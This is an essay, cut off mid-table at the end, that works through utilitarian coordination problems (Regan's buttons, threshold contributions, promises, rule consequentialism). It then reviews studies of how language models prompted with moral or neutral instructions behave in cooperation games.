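Two people can both follow act utilitarianism correctly and still get a poor result. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines Whiff and Poof, who each choose whether to push a button and can't influence each other. Each outcome is valued as a whole, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

| | Poof chooses A | Poof chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff chooses A | 10 | 0 |
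| Whiff chooses B | 0 | 6 |

If both choose B, Whiff and Poof have each done the right thing according to act utilitarianism, because either one switching to A alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. Yet the total is 4 units lower than they could have achieved together. Regan concludes that universal compliance with act utilitarianism is always compatible with the best result but doesn't guarantee it.

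Regan is discussing what is objectively right, which depends on what the other person actually does. Someone who has to decide without knowing this can only go by probabilities. If Whiff thinks Poof will choose A with probability p, the expected totals are

A: 10p

B: 6(1 − p)

A is better when 10p exceeds 6 − 6p, that is, when p is above 0.375. A utilitarian who has good evidence that the other person will choose B should therefore choose B as well, even though both would prefer that they both choose A.

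Regan accepts that A is obviously the right choice, but denies that act utilitarianism makes it so, since the theory requires each agent only to match the other. Treating both choices as equally likely, on the grounds that the agents know nothing about each other, leads both to choose A only with certain payoffs. It works in the original case, where setting p to 0.5 gives an expected total of 5 for A and 3 for B. Regan then changes one payoff, so that the total is 5 instead of 0 when Whiff chooses A and Poof chooses B. At equal odds Whiff still prefers A (7.5 against 3), but Poof now prefers B (5.5 against 5). They end up with 5, less than they would get by both choosing A or both choosing B.

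Game theorists call this kind of problem Hi-Lo. According to Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Thomas Schelling and D. H. Hodgson thought that people must depart from the usual principles of individual rationality to succeed in such games, but David Gauthier disagreed.

Hayward (2023) makes a recent version of Regan's complaint in *Doing Our "Best"?*, pointing out that act utilitarianism treats other people's conduct as part of the world to which an agent reacts. But many of those people are moral agents too, and what they do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Hayward argues that altruists who each follow individual reasons often do worse than altruists who follow "team-reasons", which concern what the group should do. In the button case, a team would choose A for both members. Hayward proposes that utilitarians accept both kinds of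 reason as fundamental. They still need individual reasons when a partner isn't reasoning as part of the team. If Poof is going to choose B, for example, doing one's part in the team's plan produces nothing.

### Three contributions out of five

Coordination is harder when a group needs only some of its members to make a sacrifice. Suppose five agents can fund a project worth 20 in total. The project needs three contributions, each costing the giver 2, and further contributions add nothing.

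| Number of givers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0 | −2 | −4 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

If all five agents give automatically, they waste 4 units. An agent's contribution of 2 units adds 20 units if exactly two of the other four give, and is wasted otherwise. If r is the probability that exactly two others will give, contributing is better when 20r is greater than 2, that is, when r is above 0.1.

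The right choice therefore depends on how likely the others are to give. If each of the other four gives with a probability of 50 percent, r is 0.375 and a utilitarian should contribute. If each gives with a probability of 90 percent, r falls to about 0.05 because the project will almost certainly succeed anyway, and a utilitarian should keep its money. At 10 percent, r is also about 0.05 because the project will almost certainly fail, and a utilitarian should again keep its money. An agent neglects beneficence if it keeps its money after learning that exactly two others have given, but not if it does so in the last two cases.

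A bad outcome can also be stable, as with the buttons. If nobody gives, each agent is right not to give, since a lone contribution would achieve nothing. Regan discusses a similar case in which a thousand people live under a dictator who will fall if 500 rebel but will execute the rebels if fewer do. If nobody rebels, everyone has complied with act utilitarianism. Jan Narveson suggested that somebody should start the uprising by "dashing through the city streets with gun in hand". Regan replies that this would achieve nothing if no single person's example could persuade anyone else to join.

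Peter Singer and others have tried to avoid such results by giving every participant an equal share of the credit for what the group achieves. This gives bad advice in the five-agent case. A fourth giver would get credit for a quarter of the 20 units, or 5, and so under this rule ought to give 2, even though the project would go ahead without that contribution. Regan shows that sharing credit can also discourage useful contributions. Suppose a project worth 50 units needs 60 people out of 100, and each person could do 1 unit of good by working alone instead. If 59 have joined, the next person would get credit for only 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83 units, and so would stay out, and the project's 50 units would be lost. Regan therefore counts only the difference each person's choice makes, given what the others do.

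Agents do a little better by deciding at random whether to give than by all giving. J. J. C. Smart suggested that people in symmetrical positions should all use the random procedure that would be best if everyone used it. In the five-agent case, each agent would give with a probability of about 85 percent. The expected total is then about 11, compared with 10 if everyone gives. It still falls short of 14 because the agents don't know who else will give. A convention that the first three agents on a list give would close this gap, provided that everyone expected the others to follow it.

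In Regan's own solution, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best outcome. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. If four of the five agents are willing and the fifth never gives, three of the four should give. If the fifth always gives, only two of the four should. If only two are willing and nobody else will give, both should keep their money.

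The first step is difficult because each agent's willingness may depend on whether it thinks the others are willing. Roy Harrod suggested a similar idea in 1936, and Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two of the book's hardest chapters arguing that it is neither. Even if Regan is right, agents who can't communicate may be unable to find out who is cooperating, and would then have to rely on probabilities.

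### Withholding help to change a partner

Giving can also affect what a partner does later. Suppose two players play ten rounds of a game in which cooperating lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, for a net gain of 2. If both always cooperate, their payoffs total 40. Now suppose one of them does not cooperate and won't start unless something changes.

A utilitarian who gives in every round produces 20, while one who never gives, to avoid being exploited, produces 0. If nothing will change the partner's behaviour, a utilitarian should keep giving, however unfair the arrangement looks, because the partner gains more than the giver loses.

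The answer may be different if a refusal would teach the partner something. Suppose the utilitarian withholds help in the first round and gives in the other nine, and that this makes the partner cooperate in those nine rounds with probability q. The utilitarian's own gifts add 18 to the total and the partner's add an expected 18q. Withholding is better when

18 + 18q > 20

which is true when q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A fairly small chance of changing the partner is enough because the lesson comes early and costs only 2 units.

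A longer refusal needs a better chance of success:

| Rounds withheld at the start | Expected total | Probability of change needed to beat constant giving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 + 18q | above 0.11 |
| 2 | 16 + 16q | above 0.25 |
| 3 | 14 + 14q | above 0.43 |
| 4 | 12 + 12q | above 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 + 10q | no probability is high enough |

Whether a single refusal produces a net gain also depends on the number of rounds left. With three rounds to go, it does only if q is above 0.5. With two to go, it can't, because even if the change were certain, it would only replace the gift that the utilitarian withheld.

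These figures assume that a partner who keeps receiving gifts will never start to cooperate. If such a partner has probability s of cooperating from the second round on even without a refusal, constant giving produces 20 + 18s, and a single refusal is better only when q exceeds s by more than 1/9. A refusal can also backfire by making a partner who was about to cooperate less willing to do so.

The economist James Buchanan analysed a similar problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. As an article in ProMarket explains, Buchanan's Samaritan gives money to someone who takes it and then doesn't work. If she stopped giving, the recipient would eventually start to work, but until then she would have to watch him go hungry. Buchanan thought that people had lost the "strategic courage" to accept this short-term pain. *The conditional altruist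 and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Sescon) quotes his view that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being".

Unlike a utilitarian, Buchanan's Samaritan helps in order to influence the recipient and gets no satisfaction from the improvement in his welfare, so she is dissatisfied when she gives and he does nothing. The ProMarket article notes that the dilemma would disappear if she valued his welfare enough, because she would then accept this arrangement. A utilitarian counts the recipient's gain and has no objection to one-sided help as such, but still faces the dilemma because there is a reason to withhold help if this would raise the total over time. In the ten-round game, a utilitarian who was content with producing 20 would pass up a chance of producing 36.

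Caring more about others may make this mistake more likely. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. An instruction to be generous could therefore make an agent worse at producing welfare in repeated games, unless the agent also considers how its partner will respond.

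### Promises among act utilitarians

Threats and promises work only if others believe them, and Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that people known to be perfect act utilitarians could not make them believable. Suppose Carla has promised to meet Tom. If both are act utilitarians, Carla will go only if going has the best consequences, which depends on whether Tom expects her. Tom will expect her only if he thinks she has a reason to go. This is circular, so the promise gives Carla no reason to go and Tom no reason to expect her. The same reasoning applies to telling the truth, since a true statement is useful only to a listener who expects it to be true.

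If Hodgson is right, a society of act utilitarians would lose two valuable practices by following the theory correctly. That wouldn't show the theory is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's ethics handout on Singer's *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* concludes only that if act utilitarianism is true, people should not believe it, or at least should not always live by it.

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and truthfulness* (1972). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly and wrongly assumes that his utilitarians can reason only from the facts stated in the example. Real people know much more. If Tom knows that people around him usually turn up when they have promised to, he has a reason to expect Carla to come that doesn't depend on her reasoning about his expectations. Carla knows he has this reason, so she should go.

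Lewis's reply shows only that act utilitarians can keep promises, not that they will. Regan takes an intermediate position. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree that both will choose A. If both then break the agreement, each has still done the best thing given what the other did. The agreement helps only if it changes their expectations enough to raise p in the earlier calculation above 0.375. Singer and J. L. Mackie argued that even a slight effect on expectations would grow as each person took account of the other's. Mackie's example is two people about to collide on a pavement, one of whom calls out "Go to your left!" Regan replies that without an established practice of communication, the other person might take the shout for a vocal exercise and ignore it.

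Act utilitarianism requires people to keep agreements where others generally keep them, and permits them to break agreements where others generally don't keep them. Regan considers this a defect, because a satisfactory theory should ensure that people develop the useful practice of keeping agreements. The problem is smaller for an agent that enters a society with working conventions, since it can learn from experience what others expect.

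Hodgson also argued that a ruler known to be an act utilitarian could never deter crime by threatening punishment, and this argument would undermine the refusals in the ten-round game. In the last round, a refusal can't influence anything later, so a utilitarian will give. The partner knows this, so a refusal in round nine can't make the partner fear another in round ten, and a utilitarian will give in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

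Regan points out that each step of Hodgson's argument tacitly assumes that what the ruler does has no effect on what people expect the ruler to do. If that is true, punishment does no good and a utilitarian is right not to punish. But if punishment can change expectations, Hodgson has given no reason why a utilitarian couldn't use it. In the ten-round game, the probability q already reflects this. A partner who is certain to receive help whatever happens has a q of 0, and withholding help from that partner only wastes welfare.

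### Rules and the fear of being sacrificed

Trust matters most when an agent's theory permits it to harm the people it deals with. Imagine a group in which, in one period out of ten, sacrificing a member would raise total welfare by 4, even after counting the victim's loss. A policy of making these sacrifices gains an average of 0.4 per period. But members who hear of the policy may withdraw from the group because they fear being next, and each withdrawal costs 2 per period. If w is the expected number of members who withdraw, the policy pays only when

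0.4 > 2w

which means when w is below 0.2. In a group of 20, the policy would do more harm than good if each member had more than a 1 percent chance of withdrawing. One frightened member costs five times as much as the policy gains.

Considerations like these led the economist John Harsanyi to prefer the rule version of utilitarianism. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) rejects Richard Brandt and David Lyons's view that the act and rule versions are equivalent. He attributes the basic difference to two effects that he says philosophers had almost completely neglected. A moral rule changes what people expect of one another (the expectation effect) and what they have reason to do (the incentive effect). For example, if people broke promises whenever that did slightly more good, others could rely on promises less and would have less reason to do anything in return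 for one. Harsanyi also analyses three voting situations to show that the two versions give different advice even when the only problem is coordination.

Brad Hooker has developed the idea into a full moral theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, an act is wrong if it is prohibited by the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the greatest expected value. The condition is acceptance by an overwhelming majority rather than by everyone because rules about punishing offenders would have no use if everyone accepted the code.

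The calculation also subtracts the burden of teaching the code. Suppose a simple code would produce a value of n once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code would produce n + 5. If teaching the simple code subtracts 1 and teaching the demanding one subtracts 7, the simple code has the higher net value, n − 1 compared with n − 2. Children start out caring mostly about themselves and a few others, so teaching them to make constant sacrifices for strangers would be very hard. Rule consequentialism can therefore demand much less giving than act utilitarianism. An agent that gives moderately might be following rule consequentialism correctly, although the argument rests on facts about raising children that may not apply to an artificial agent.

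### Whether a full count makes rules unnecessary

Act utilitarians can reply that they already count everything Harsanyi and Hooker mention. J. J. C. Smart's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* defines the rightness of an act by its total consequences, which include any fear it causes. If a sacrifice gains 4 but drives away one member, which lowers the total by 2 each period, the gain is gone after two periods. An act utilitarian who expects this won't make the sacrifice, even without a rule against it.

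The reply works when the act itself causes the fear, but it works less well when people are afraid because they know in advance how the agent makes decisions. Suppose the members have read the agent's instructions, and those who were going to leave have left. An occasion for a sacrifice then arises, and nobody will ever find out what the agent does. Refusing would bring no one back, so the act utilitarian gains 4 by going ahead. Rule consequentialism still forbids the sacrifice, because general acceptance of a rule that permits it would frighten people away, even though no single act under that rule appears to do so.

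Regan's discussion of punishment suggests how an act utilitarian might respond. He accepts that it could be very bad for people to be unalterably convinced that a ruler is an act utilitarian. But the harm then comes from their belief, and no particular decision by the ruler causes it. An act utilitarian can consider this harm earlier, when choosing what kind of agent to become or what to promise. If publicly committing itself never to sacrifice a member would prevent the withdrawals, making that commitment is an act with good consequences. The commitment has to be hard to undo, though, because the members will trust it only if they think it will hold even when a sacrifice would be beneficial.

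Critics argue that the rule version collapses into act utilitarianism. If a secret sacrifice would do more good than harm, then the rule "never sacrifice a member" seems worse than the same rule with an exception for secret sacrifices. We can add an exception for every other case in which following the rule would do less good than breaking it, until the rule permits exactly what act utilitarianism permits.

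Rule consequentialists answer that a rule should be judged by the effects of people accepting it, which include more than the effects of people following it. A public rule that forbids sacrifices "except in secret" would reassure nobody. Long lists of exceptions are hard to teach, and they tempt people to decide that an exception applies whenever it suits them. The better code will therefore have fairly simple rules, and following them will sometimes produce less good than breaking them would.

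That answer invites the opposite charge, that the theory is incoherent or worships rules, because it tells someone who cares about good consequences to obey a rule even when breaking it would do more good. The encyclopedia's reply to the charge of incoherence is that rule consequentialism contains no overriding commitment to produce the most good. This reply is more convincing if the case for the theory rests on its agreement with our moral convictions, as Hooker's does, than if it rests on the idea that only consequences matter. A utilitarian in the sense used here is much closer to the second position, so the charge has more force.

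The usual answer to the rule-worship objection is that the best code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. We can use the sacrifice example to estimate roughly where that exception might begin. If a policy of sacrificing members in one period out of ten would cause three members to withdraw, each sacrifice would have to gain more than 60 to be worthwhile (60 ÷ 10 = 3 × 2). Limiting sacrifices to true disasters might frighten fewer people, which would lower this threshold. The boundary is vague, but a rule with such an exception is still different from act utilitarianism, which would permit the sacrifice for any net gain after counting side effects.

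### Universalization without concern for welfare

Universalization, as economists use the term, means asking "what if everyone did that?" It need not involve any concern for other people, though it resembles utilitarian reasoning and often gives the same answer in simple games. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) defines a universalizing agent as one who chooses the strategy that would maximize *her own* payoff if all the others behaved as she does. Many economists call this reasoning Kantian, but Grillo observes that it is closer to rule consequentialism, because it depends on the consequences of everyone acting alike.

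In a prisoner's dilemma, the universalizing agent cooperates because she does better when both cooperate than when both defect. The utilitarian cooperates because this raises the total. Their choices come apart in other situations:

| Situation | Utilitarian | Universalizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, and the other person will choose B | Chooses B, for a total of 6 | Chooses A, for a total of 0 |
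| Five agents, and three others are already giving | Keeps its money, for a total of 14 | Gives, for a total of 12 |
| A stranger who needs help and could never return it | Helps if the stranger gains more than the helper loses | Has no reason to help |

The second row assumes that the five agents share the project's benefits equally, so each ends up with 2 if all give and 0 if none do. The universalizing agent ignores what the others will actually do in the first two rows, and the stranger's welfare in the third. Alger and Weibull soften that last result by treating such cases as if everyone had the same chance of being in each position, which gives the agent a reason to help because she might have been the one in need. Their agents also give some weight to their actual payoffs, as well as to what would happen if everyone acted alike.

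Differences between people also make it unclear what "doing the same" means. Grillo gives an example of two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by the income that person keeps. If each looks after their own interests, the richer person contributes 1.5 and the poorer contributes nothing, for payoffs of 2.25 and 1.5. Suppose instead they decide that "doing the same" means contributing the same share of income, and each gives half. The payoffs become 3 and 1, so the combined payoff rises from 3.75 to 4 but the poorer person is worse off.

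Grillo proposes that people behave alike when their choices together give each of them an equal gain over the uncooperative outcome. The poorer person would then contribute about 0.19 and the richer about 1.81, for payoffs of 1.625 and 2.375, which again total 4. If the payoffs measure welfare, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The requirement that everyone benefit from cooperation comes from an idea of fair bargaining that isn't part of utilitarianism.

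### What a test may fairly demand

A test of agents prompted to be utilitarian can fairly require them to consider how others will respond, but not to follow rule utilitarianism unless the prompt asks for it. An agent that is told to maximize total welfare and makes a beneficial sacrifice that nobody will discover has followed act utilitarianism correctly, even though a rule consequentialist would object. The test case must establish that nobody will discover the sacrifice. Otherwise, an agent that refuses because it expects people to find out may be considering the consequences more carefully than the experimenter did.

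To check for this attention, the experimenter can give the agent different evidence about the others in each worked example and see whether its choices change as they should. In the button game, the agent should choose B if the other player chose A in two of ten earlier games, and A if the other player chose A in six. In the five-agent game, it should give if it learns that exactly two others have given, and keep its money if it learns that three have. In the ten-round game, an early refusal makes sense with partners who reformed after a refusal in eight of 20 cases, but not with partners who did so in only one. An agent that always cooperates or always retaliates will get some of these cases right by luck, so the experimenter needs to test both versions of each.

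Scores should depend on what the agent could have known. If two agents without a history both choose B and finish with 6 units instead of 10, that doesn't show that either has misunderstood utilitarianism. A high rate of cooperation doesn't show that an agent cares about total welfare either, because a self-interested player also cooperates when a partner is likely to return the favour. In the last round, a self-interested player stops giving because the partner can no longer return the favour, while a utilitarian still gives because the partner gains 3 units and the giver loses only 1. A universalizing agent would also give in the last round, so telling it apart from a utilitarian requires a recipient who can never be in a position to give.

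## How morally prompted agents play games with incentives

A utilitarian player should change its choices when the payoffs change, when other players respond differently, and when a group needs only some of its members to act. Researchers have tested language models for each of these adjustments, but mostly with prompts that asked for altruism, cooperation or Kantian reasoning, or with no moral instruction. These experiments show the behaviour that a utilitarian prompt would have to change, but not whether it would do so.

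### Responses to payoffs

Without a moral prompt, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. As first movers, people in an earlier experiment cooperated 18 to 43 percent of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated 94 to 100 percent of the time.

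The model's choices as second mover suggest that this is not concern about the total payoff, though it could look like it. The table covers three of the six sets of payoffs.

| Total if both cooperate | Total if only one cooperates | Total if both defect | GPT-4o cooperates after cooperation | GPT-4o cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 30 | 90% | 2% |
| 110 | 100 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
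| 150 | 100 | 60 | 98% | 2% |

If the points represent welfare, a utilitarian second mover should always cooperate after a defection, because this raises the total to 100 from 60 or less, and there are no later rounds in which refusing could help. With the payoffs in the first row, it should also defect after cooperation, because the total is then 100 instead of 90. GPT-4o instead reciprocated, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection.

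Lu and colleagues then changed the system prompt to describe the agent either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted alike. Cooperation stayed high under both prompts and still didn't respond to the payoffs as either prompt implies it should. Not all models are this insensitive to payoffs. With no moral prompt, the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in this game, as expected of a self-interested player.

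More recent models without a moral prompt also fail to adjust. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in a shared-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

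If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) units. If each contributes 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. Contributing nothing therefore produces a larger expected total than meeting the target only when p is below 0.5. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, each player expects to keep 36 units if nobody contributes and 20 if the group meets the target.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributed units disappear and help nobody. This is wasteful help by the standard set out earlier, but a researcher who measured only cooperation would count it as generosity.

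Huynh and colleagues also tried a neutral description of the game, with and without a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
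| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group's total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stating a goal mostly stopped Claude Haiku and Gemini from contributing when the risk of catastrophe was zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to a full share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why the others contributed when the risk was 10 percent, but not why they contributed when it was zero.

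The researchers didn't test a goal of maximizing the group's payoff, which a utilitarian prompt would supply, so they can't tell whether any explicit goal would have helped or only a selfish one. Knowing the payoffs may not be enough to change how much models contribute. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked which strategy paid more on average, and their answers changed with the risk even though their contributions hardly did.

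### Moral stories without a moral theory

A prompt can also give a game moral stakes without telling the agent what to value. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in three moral settings and a neutral one, without giving them an explicit goal. In the moral settings, cooperating meant reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner, protecting users' privacy, or making a household cleaner without harming the environment.

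| Model | Cooperation, neutral setting | Cooperation, moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more in the moral settings, but none did so consistently. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because the public goods game allows partial contributions, which GPT-4o often made. DeepSeek-R1 mostly contributed everything or nothing, so partial contributions explain little of the difference in how much it cooperated in the two games.

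Most models cooperated more in the reporting setting, where only the business partner stood to lose, than in settings where the harm fell on users or the environment. A utilitarian would not favour a partner over outsiders, so the result resembles neglect of strangers. But Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models cooperated more in the reporting setting because the two players were partners there and competitors in the other settings.

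The privacy game shows why cooperation alone is a poor measure of utilitarianism. Suppose 100 people choose between two companies each month, and each user brings a profit of 1. If both companies respect privacy, they earn 50 each. If one violates it, that company earns 75 and the other earns 25. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the number of users to 60 and each company earns 30. The first violation leaves combined profit at 100, so the case against it depends only on the harm to users, which the payoffs leave out. The second raises the violator's profit by 5 but lowers combined profit by 40. A utilitarian would object to both violations, for partly different reasons. An agent that just follows a rule about privacy would make the same choices.

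### Partners who defect

The fullest test of altruistic and selfish prompts is *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), which used GPT-3.5, a very old model now. Phelps and Russell assigned the model one of five kinds of role, each with three wordings. The altruistic roles included a "selfless philanthropist" and the selfish ones a "cunning strategist". One cooperative wording, someone who "always seeks the best outcome for all parties involved", is fairly close to utilitarianism, but they report results only for the three cooperative wordings combined.

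| Role | Rounds of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in a dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| No moral role | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles ranked as expected in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, agents given the cooperative role cooperated only six points more than agents given no moral role. The two groups also responded similarly to their partners, so reciprocity may have been the model's default.

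Each agent played six rounds against a scripted partner. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two copied the agent's previous move, with one starting by cooperating and the other by defecting. In all three versions of GPT-3.5, the odds that agents in cooperative roles would cooperate were roughly four to six times higher with the partner who always cooperated than with the one who always defected. Altruistic agents made a similar distinction in the two older versions. In the newest version, they cooperated at least 75 percent of the time whatever the partner did.

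The newest models prompted to be altruistic also came closest to the utilitarian answer, but partly by luck. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got nothing and the defector got $7. Against a constant defector, cooperating produced a total of $7 a round, compared with $6 for defecting. With the copying partner that started by defecting, cooperating throughout produced 7 + (5 × 10) = $57 over six rounds, compared with $36 for defecting throughout. Constant cooperation gave the highest total with all four partners because none of them would start cooperating in response to defection. An altruist who ignored incentive effects would therefore have made the same choices as a utilitarian who considered them.

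Backmann and colleagues also varied the opponent. Of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often matched its opponent's previous move, and it largely stopped cooperating with opponents who always defected. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly in the public goods game but defected against everyone in the prisoner's dilemma. In the environmental setting, an agent that pollutes because its rival does harms people who had no part in the dispute. A utilitarian would do this only if it might change the rival's behaviour, which is impossible when the rival is scripted to always defect.

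Punishments and rewards are meant to change other people's behaviour. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game without a moral prompt or a stated goal. In each round, an agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from the recipient.

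| Players | Average contribution | Choices to contribute 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
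| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode the most, though the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing maximized its own payoff when nobody could punish it. That is correct for a selfish player, so its failure to cooperate doesn't show that it misunderstood the game. A prompt to maximize the group's total payoff might have changed its behavior substantially.

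People punished more than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, but a utilitarian would also be slower to punish than to reward. A reward moves one token from one player to another, so it leaves the total unchanged and is worthwhile if it increases later contributions at all. A punishment destroys four tokens. Each contributed token raises the total by 0.6, so a punishment must increase later contributions by about 6.7 tokens (4 ÷ 0.6) to make up for that loss.

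An agent can also seem utilitarian because it barely responds to what happens in the game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play ten rounds of a public goods game with neutral, cooperative or competitive wording. Human contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly on average at every size. The wording made no overall difference to the models' contributions. When Teo pointed out the final round to the largest model, it almost always contributed its usual amount.

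A utilitarian would also keep contributing in the final round, because each token produced 1.6 tokens for the group. But these agents did so without a moral theory in their prompt, and giving in the last round is evidence of utilitarianism only if a neutral prompt doesn't produce it. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round, so last-round giving could still be a useful test for them.

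Teo also found that when the largest model was told the others' average contribution, it raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each additional token in that average, much as people do. A utilitarian in this game would instead contribute everything regardless of what the others gave, unless holding back would change what they did later.

### Coordination

Universalization can help agents share a resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so the stock doesn't shrink as long as the agents together catch no more than half of it. When the lake is full, that allows 10 tons per agent.

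Most models exhausted the resource quickly in this game and in two equivalent ones about grazing and pollution. GPT-4o did best but kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53 percent of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This raised average survival across the three games by four months.

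The sentence asked the agent to imagine everyone acting alike and also gave it the sustainable limit. Smaller models may have needed only the limit, since models' ability to choose a sustainable amount on their own correlated closely with how long the resource lasted. A control prompt could test this by giving the limit without mentioning what everyone does.

As in the button game, universalization can lead an agent away from the utilitarian choice. Suppose the lake is full and the other four agents will take 12 tons each, for a total of 48. With many months left, a utilitarian should take only 2 tons so that the stock recovers fully, but an agent that asks what would happen if everyone did the same may still take 10. Piatti and colleagues tested a related problem without the universalization sentence. When they added a newcomer whose only goal was profit, the share of runs with GPT-4o agents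 that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 percent.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a similar experiment with agents that share limited computing resources. Some had prompts to maximize their own payoff and others had Kantian prompts. The paper reports, with several qualifications, that models can reproduce Kantian reasoning. The results depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, so "Kantian" is apparently no more precise an instruction than "utilitarian". Weaker models sometimes seemed more effective.

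Some groups fail because their members all reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model with the same information had to divide their requests so that the group could complete eight jobs. Groups of the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Agents requested the main option about as often with different numbers as with a common one, so the gain came from how the requests were divided within each group. In the earlier example of five agents and a project that needs three contributions, a utilitarian prompt would give all five the same aim but wouldn't specify which three should contribute. Private numbers could settle that, much as the list did in that example.

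Groups of different models have the opposite problem. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini always reached the target, because nearly every copy contributed exactly its share. When a copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped, even when its last two units were needed. When the risk was high, a utilitarian playing alongside Qwen would have had good reason to contribute more than its share to cover a likely shortfall.

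*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different person, with a single agent that served everyone. The agents in a team could exchange messages, and no agent had a moral prompt. In one task, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get repairs into a software release before a deadline. The third involved urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, with each patient's information spread over several calls. The scores in the table are percentages of the best achievable result.

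| Task | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
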